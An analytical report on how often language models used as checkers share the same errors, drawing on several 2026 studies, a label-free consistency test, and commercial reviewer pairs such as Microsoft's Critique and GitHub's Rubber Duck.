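Kohli found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each pair was the most common choice among 100 people.

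A majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the pairs, barely better than the best single model's 71.8%. If the models had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, the vote would have been right on about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs. With independent errors, the expected number would be less than one.

The models all agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with 63.1% of the rest. Unanimity was therefore a useful signal, but the models were still wrong on about 9% of the pairs they agreed on. Nine independent voters of this accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

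The models were wrong about 32% of the time on average, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. With these averages, when one of two typical models from the group is wrong, the other is also wrong about 59% of the time, compared with 32% if their errors were independent. So a second model that is 68% accurate overall is right on only about 41% of the questions the first gets wrong. When both are wrong, they can still disagree, because each question has two wrong answers.

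Some of the overlap could come from questions with no clear answer, since the sample deliberately included many on which people disagreed. Kohli adjusted for human disagreement and found that it explained only 6.8% of the gap between 72% and 94%, or up to 13.5% with a finer adjustment. On the questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

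Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and slightly lowered the accuracy of the vote, to 69.2%. The models did not see one another's reasoning, so they must have reached the same wrong conclusions separately.

### The same model with new instructions

A group of models did better on a more clear-cut task in *SynthAVE*, a study by Amazon researchers (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026). The models checked whether product descriptions supported details such as "color: silver" and answered correct, incorrect or unknown. Seven models from different families each worked with three sets of instructions, which gave 21 judges for 12,726 products.

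The average error correlation was 0.53 between judges that used the same model with different instructions and 0.34 between judges that used models from different developers. Together, the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Three judges averaged 91.8% accuracy when each used a different model, compared with 89.9% when all three used the same model with different instructions.

Unlike Kohli's group, the full panel clearly beat its best member, by about 95% to 92.1%. An expert who reviewed 100 of its unanimous verdicts overturned none of them. This result isn't directly comparable with Kohli's 90.9%, because these verdicts had also matched the label that the product's description was written to fit. The researchers accepted that label without a full human review for the 89% of products where the panel agreed with it, so an error shared by the panel and the label would usually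 count as a correct answer.

The reviewed errors show how the same text can mislead many judges. One description of a wall clock did not mention an alarm, and the panel had to check the detail that the clock had none. The right verdict was "unknown," but the panel marked the detail correct.

Adding more models to a group does not remove the errors that every model makes. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the error correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small sample, but on problems that every model gets wrong, no checker from the group would supply the right answer.

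### Proving a shared error without an answer key

The studies above needed reference answers to identify shared errors, but an operator usually has none. Gorbett and colleagues devised a test that doesn't need them. It pairs a claim with its opposite to prove that some of these errors occurred.

Their example pairs the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 with the claim that it is larger. Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both has made an error, which can be detected without knowing which claim is false. If two models each accept both claims, they share that error. The researchers call the proportion of such cases the consistency floor, and it is the minimum rate of false agreement.

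Suppose two models judge 100 of these pairs, and both accept the false claim in ten, so false agreement is 10%. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim, so false agreement can be proved in 6% of pairs without an answer key. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim, so the models do not both contradict themselves. For example, both could give consistent verdicts by accepting "larger" and rejecting "smaller" when the correct answer is "smaller."

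Collecting more unlabeled claims cannot prove that these remaining errors exist, because the models' verdicts would be the same if the other claim in a pair were the true one, and a shared error would then be a shared right answer. The test also requires exactly one true claim in each pair. If a careless rewrite makes both claims true, two models that correctly accept both will appear to share an error.

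The researchers applied the test in a study of 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion weights. The study's five datasets covered simple facts, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, whether one text follows from another, and whether film reviews are positive. The test used only four of them, because the misconceptions dataset had no suitable opposites.

The study obtained each model's verdict on a claim in two ways. One was the probability the model assigned to "yes" when asked whether the claim was true. The other was a probe, a simple formula that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. The researchers fitted the probes on labeled claims using two methods, mass-mean and logistic.

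Many models answered "yes" too readily, which led to false agreement on 30.2% of false claims. After the researchers adjusted the cutoff so that the models accepted as many claims as the mass-mean probes, the rate fell to 13.3%, compared with 9.1% for the probes. The probes did better because they were more accurate, even though their errors were at least as correlated as the models' errors.

With the adjusted cutoff, the consistency test proved 30–78% of the false agreement in the models' answers, depending on the dataset. On three of the datasets, typically 8–37% of what two models both accepted was false, and the test could prove without labels that at least 2–11% was false. It found much less of the probes' false agreement on some datasets, because the probes rarely contradicted themselves. A low result can therefore mean either that two checkers share few errors or that their errors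 are consistent.

An operator can also use confidence to decide which agreements to review. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both mass-mean probes accepted, starting with those closest to either probe's cutoff. Among the top 10%, about 23% were false, compared with 10% in a random sample. Ranking by the more accurate probe's confidence alone worked slightly better, but an operator would need labels to know which probe is more accurate.

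### Whether another family helps

Several of these studies compared error correlations within and across model families. All of them found lower correlations across families, but most of the differences were small.

| Study | Task | Within a family | Across families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Relations between two sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen | Four older tests | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen | Harder exam questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
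| Gorbett and colleagues, mass-mean probes | True or false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, logistic probes | True or false claims | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Scarinci and colleagues | Product details | 0.53 (same model) | 0.34 |

Correlations for individual pairs differ widely from the averages. Kohli's study included only two same-family pairs, and its three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

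In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, lower correlation between models did not much reduce false agreement, in which both models accept a false claim. With mass-mean probes, the rate of false agreement was 9.8% for models from the same family and 8.9% for models from different families. With logistic probes, the rates were 8.4% and 8.9%, respectively.

This is partly because two families had only one model each. Those models appeared only in cross-family pairs and were less accurate than average. When the researchers left them out, error rates were about equal in the two groups, and the correlation was still lower across families. But false agreement fell by only about one point with mass-mean probes and stayed at 8.4% with logistic probes.

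The formula for false agreement explains why, since about half of the overlap was what independent models with the same error rates would produce, and using models from different families does not reduce that half. With mass-mean probes, it reduced the other half, which is due to correlation, from 4.9% to 3.8% of false claims. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

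This seems to contradict Lu and colleagues, who found that cross-family checkers helped most. The two experiments measured different things.

| | Gorbett and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Fixed claims that neither model wrote | A solver's own solutions |
| Procedure | Both models judge each claim separately | The checker reads and judges the solution |
| Pairs | Same family and cross-family | Same model, same family and cross-family |
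| Measure | Share of false claims that both accept | Verifier gain |
| Tasks | Facts, reading and film reviews | Mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge |
| Verdicts in the family comparison | Probes of internal activity | Written verdicts |

Both findings can be true because the comparison by Gorbett and colleagues leaves out self-checking, which produced the smallest gains for Lu and colleagues. The product study suggests that switching from the same model to a different one has a larger effect than switching families usually does. If the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.34 in the blind check with two possible answers and error rates of 30% and 20%, the accuracy of accepted answers would rise from 80.7% to 83.6%.

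A checker that reads a solver's work may also make errors that it would not make when judging fixed claims. If it comes from the same model family as the solver, it may accept a faulty argument because it would have made the same one. Gorbett and colleagues acknowledge that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's writing, but they did not test this. Their tasks also resemble the knowledge questions on which Lu and colleagues found smaller gains from any kind of checker.

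Lu and colleagues' ranking partly reflects which solvers each checker judged. Their stronger evidence is about similar solutions rather than model family. This evidence is compatible with a weak effect of family, because two models from different families can be very similar.

The case for using a different model as the checker is therefore stronger than the case for switching to any particular model family. To settle whether changing family helps, researchers could label every error in one solver's answers, then give the unlabeled answers to equally accurate checkers from the same family and from others. Until then, an operator can learn more by testing candidate checkers on a labeled sample of the solver's answers than by looking at who developed the checkers.

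### Why both models miss an error

Researchers have proposed several causes of shared errors, and the evidence for them varies.

Models may make some of the same errors because they learned the same false claims from shared public training text, but this explanation is mostly conjecture. Models with the same architecture or developer share more errors, which fits the explanation, but they also share training methods. None of the studies in this section varied only the training data.

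**Shared misconceptions.** Ron and colleagues traced failures in programs by different models to the same wrong circle. For factual claims, Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors cluster around popular misconceptions and misleading wording, which would explain why switching model families helps so little. They did not test that explanation.

Errors that models share because they rely on the same faulty source have been only partly measured. The product descriptions and the ambiguous specification both led separate models to the same errors. A document that clearly states a falsehood is a different case, because a checker that only compares answers with the document can be expected to accept the falsehood, whatever model family the checker belongs to. How often this happens in practice is unknown.

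**A persuasive draft (partly measured).** In the biography experiment with Llama 65B, more claims were true when the model answered its checking questions without seeing the draft. That version also had the model answer each question separately, so the effect of hiding the draft is uncertain. The idea that a fluent argument persuades a checker, beyond giving it an answer to repeat, is still a conjecture.

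**A strong solver's subtle errors (measured, cause uncertain).** Zhou and colleagues found that checkers catch a smaller share of a strong solver's errors, but their explanation, that these errors involve fewer contradictions, rests mainly on examples. Similarity between models may add to the problem, since both Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found that errors overlap more among accurate models. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, on difficult science and mathematics questions, and still found that models from different developers shared confident errors more often than chance would predict.

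## Pairs in commercial use

Some companies now offer products in which a model from one developer reviews the work of a model from another. They expect the reviewer to notice what the first model missed, but measurements of shared errors only partly support this assumption. Microsoft and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, have both published results for such pairs.

### Microsoft's Critique

Researcher is an agent in Microsoft's Copilot that searches the web and a company's own files and writes a report. On 30 March 2026, Microsoft added a review stage called Critique. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post by a Microsoft employee, explains how it works. One model plans the task, searches and writes a draft. A second model checks whether the sources are reputable and suit the subject, whether the report covers what the user asked for, and whether every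 key claim has a precise citation.

The reviewer writes the improved report itself instead of accepting or rejecting the draft, so the pair does not depend on how well the first model uses criticism. But Microsoft describes no further check of the final text, and without one, any error the reviewer introduces would reach the user.

The announcement mentioned models from OpenAI and Anthropic without assigning them roles, but Microsoft's support page says GPT writes the draft and Claude reviews it. The general release seems to be late. In April, Microsoft (2026) planned it for July, but on 4 August it still listed the feature as in development. In September, the support page still limited Critique to members of Frontier, Microsoft's early-access program. A company's administrator must also allow Anthropic's models. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* describes Critique as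 the automatic default once they are allowed, while the other support page tells users to select it from a menu.

Researcher also has a mode called Council, in which an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each write a full report. A judge model then summarizes where the reports agree and differ. This resembles a blind check, but two reports that agree can still both be wrong. The announcement gives benchmark results for Critique but not for Council.

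### How DRACO scores a report

Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks in ten fields, including finance, medicine and law. Researchers from universities and from Perplexity, which has a competing research agent, created the tasks. According to *DRACO* (2026), they started with requests made to Perplexity's agent in September and October 2025 where the user seemed unhappy with the answer. A language model then removed personal details and rewrote the requests as larger, more precise tasks.

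Twenty-six experts, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, developed the grading criteria with help from a language model. A second expert reviewed each task's list of criteria. If Perplexity's agent then scored above 90%, the task went back for revision, as about 45% of tasks did. The finished lists average 39 criteria. About half concern factual accuracy, and the rest cover breadth and depth, presentation and citations.

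A language model acts as the judge and decides whether a report meets each criterion. Every criterion has a weight, which is negative if it describes something a report should avoid:

score = total weight of all criteria met / total of the positive weights

If the positive weights add up to 200, a report that meets criteria worth 120 but also contains a fault weighted −20 scores 100/200, or 50%. A negative result counts as zero.

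The factual accuracy score mostly measures whether a report states particular facts correctly, as 20.1 of its 20.5 criteria per task require. It does not measure the share of the report's claims that are true, so a false statement lowers the score only if it conflicts with one of the criteria. A reviewer can therefore raise the score by adding missing facts without correcting any errors. Deleting doubtful claims raises it little, although such deletions accounted for much of the improvement in some of the research trials.

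The main judge was Gemini-3-Pro, and the researchers repeated the grading with two other models. The table gives the scores of five of the seven systems they tested.

| System | Judge: GPT-5.2 | Judge: Gemini-3-Pro | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.4 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| Perplexity's agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 43.3 | 67.2 | 70.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search and code tools | 42.7 | 59.8 | 70.1 |
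| Google's agent (Gemini) | 37.8 | 59.0 | 61.4 |
| OpenAI's agent (o3) | 31.7 | 52.1 | 49.4 |

All three judges ranked these systems in the same order, but their scores differ too much to compare results from different judges. Steel.dev, which maintains a list of DRACO results, warns that the choice of judge shifts scores by 10–25 points. The Claude judge gave Claude Opus 4.6 about ten points more than the Gemini judge did, but gave OpenAI's agent about three points less. The Claude judge may favor writing by Claude models, or the two judges may interpret some criteria differently.

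### Two baselines for Critique

With GPT-5.2 as the judge, Critique scored 7.0 points more than Perplexity Deep Research with Claude Opus 4.6, the best system in the DRACO paper. That puts Critique at about 57.4. Microsoft took Perplexity's score from the paper and did not retest the system.

The two products also differ in their drafting models and software, so Microsoft's 7.0-point lead does not isolate the effect of the reviewer. In the DRACO results, Perplexity's agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 scored 7.7 points more than the same model with ordinary search and code tools. Upgrading the agent from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 raised its score by 7.1 points, about as much as Microsoft's lead. The choice of tasks may also have put Perplexity at a slight disadvantage, since they came from requests that its agent had apparently handled badly.

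The gains on separate dimensions are measured against a different baseline, Researcher with a single model. Over that baseline, gauravanand reports gains of 3.33 points for breadth and depth, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. Citation quality also improved significantly. The gains were statistically significant in eight of the ten fields, all except academic questions and searches for a single obscure fact.

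This comparison is more informative because both versions belong to the same product. It would isolate the effect of the review stage if the same model wrote the drafts in both versions, but Microsoft does not name the model in the single-model version. If that model was weaker than the one that drafts for Critique, part of the gain came from better drafts.

Even with identical drafts, the comparison would not show whether the reviewer has to come from another model family. Testing that would require a third version, in which GPT reviewed its own draft in a new session with the same computing budget.

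The size of the gains is also hard to interpret. Smith (2026), in *Microsoft Refines Research Agent's Depth, Quality By Tapping Anthropic and OpenAI Models*, gives Microsoft's relative improvements as 32% for breadth and depth and 46% for presentation. These percentages fit the point gains only if single-model Researcher started at about 10 points for breadth and 7 for presentation. Both would be implausibly low on a 0-to-100 scale. The systems in the DRACO paper scored between 58 and 90 for presentation with Gemini-3-Pro as the judge.

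The points may instead be each dimension's contribution to the total score. If so, factual accuracy gained less than breadth or presentation, even though it has about half of the criteria and so probably had the most points available. Microsoft attributes the gain in factual accuracy to Critique challenging weak claims, but the reviewer could have earned the same points by adding facts missing from the draft.

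### GitHub's reviewer for code

GitHub's Copilot command-line tool is an agent that plans and writes changes to a program, and it has a reviewer called Rubber Duck. When GitHub introduced Rubber Duck, GPT-5.4 reviewed the work of Claude models. In May 2026, GitHub upgraded that reviewer to GPT-5.5 and added a Claude reviewer for sessions that run on GPT (GitHub, 2026).

The main agent can request a review after making a plan, after writing complex code, after writing tests but before running them, or when it gets stuck. It usually skips the review for small changes. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the reviewer describes each problem and its effect, rates its severity and suggests a fix. The reviewer can read the files but not change them, and the main agent decides what to do with the advice. GitHub configured the reviewer to ignore style, formatting and naming, which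 should prevent many trivial objections.

GitHub tested the same drafting model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without GPT-5.4 as its reviewer on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems from real projects. Adding the reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 alone. GitHub does not give the size of that gap. If it was four percentage points, for example, the reviewer added about three.

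The reviewer helped more on problems that involve at least three files and normally take 70 or more steps. Sonnet scored 3.8% higher with the reviewer on these problems and 4.8% higher on the hardest ones. GitHub does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative gains.

The results are evidence that review by a second model helps with hard programming problems. They don't show that the reviewer has to come from another family, because GitHub reports no results for Sonnet reviewed by another copy of Sonnet, or for GPT-5.4 working alone. If GPT-5.4 is the better programmer, Sonnet may have gained from its ability rather than its different training. Song's test with planted errors didn't rule this out either. Opus alone solved more problems than the pair, so a user with access to Opus might not need the reviewer.

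GitHub gives only examples of the errors the reviewer found. In one, a loop overwrote the same entry on every pass, which silently dropped three of four categories from every search. GitHub does not report what share of errors the reviewer found or how many of its objections were false alarms. The main agent can ignore a false alarm, but it can also act on one and break working code. The overall success rate includes any such damage but does not show how much there was.

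### Cost and delay

Neither company has published figures for what its reviewer costs or how long it takes. GitHub acknowledges that each review adds delay and model usage, but argues that reviews can reduce both overall by preventing failed attempts.

A review lowers the average cost of a success only if it raises the success rate by a larger proportion than it raises the cost of an attempt. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its attempts and each attempt costs $1, so a success costs $2 on average. If a review adds 20 cents per attempt, the success rate has to reach 60% to keep the cost of a success at $2. At 55%, a success would cost about $2.18. The extra 18 cents may still be worth paying, because a failure can also waste a programmer's time.

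For research reports, the extra computation a reviewer needs depends mainly on how much of the source material it reads. In the DRACO tests, Perplexity's agent with Claude Opus 4.6 read an average of 779,000 tokens per task and wrote about 8,800, in about four minutes. A reviewer that read only the finished report would add about 1% to the amount read, but it could not confirm that the cited pages support the report's claims. Rereading all the source material would nearly double the amount read. Microsoft does not specify how much of the source material Critique's reviewer reads.

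### Businesses that check one AI with another

Many people make their own pairs by asking a second AI service the same question. Databox's *Using AI You Don't Trust* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of more than 100 business users. In the previous 30 days, 37% had checked an answer by asking a different AI, the most common method, and 23% had recalculated the figures from the source data.

Survey respondents also saw an AI-written business summary with three errors, along with the underlying data. They had to pick out the errors from a list that also contained three false objections. Only 5% found all three errors and 25% found none, and the average was about one error per person. Twenty-eight percent picked at least one false objection.

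People who recalculated figures from source data found nearly three times as many errors as those who asked a second AI. Databox concludes that a second AI's answer is not a real check. The result fits the evidence that new information helps more than another opinion, but the survey didn't measure the accuracy of the two methods, and people who recalculate may be more careful in general. Each group contained at most a few dozen people, and some may have belonged to both, since respondents could choose several methods. Databox sells software that connects AI to a company's data, so it benefits from the conclusion.

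*Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports on a study of UK business leaders by the market research company GWI. Of these leaders, 81% used AI every day, and 56% had made a major decision based on AI output that later proved wrong or misleading. The consequences included delayed decisions, reported by 36%, and customer complaints, reported by 35%. These figures include only errors that someone discovered, so a larger share of AI users may be relying on wrong answers without knowing it. They also do not show whether leaders who checked one AI with another made fewer bad decisions than those who did not.

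### What records of use can show

A company that runs a solver-checker pair can measure how the pair operates without knowing which answers are correct. It can record what each review costs, how long it takes, how often the draft changes and how often the solver acts on an objection. If it switches the checker off for a random share of tasks, it can also measure the checker's total effect on cost and delay, including savings from any failed attempts the checker prevents.

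The records cannot show whether the changes are improvements. If a reviewer changes 30 of 100 reports, it might have corrected an error in each of the 30, or corrected 18 and introduced a new error in the other 12. The rate of change is 30% either way. User complaints are a poor substitute for checking, since in Databox's test even people with the source data in front of them found only about a third of the errors.

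To measure accuracy, a company needs people to fact-check a sample of reports. The sample must include reports that the reviewer left unchanged, because those contain the errors that both models missed. In programming, automated tests and later bug reports provide a cheaper but partial measure, since they reveal only the faults that the tests cover or that someone notices.
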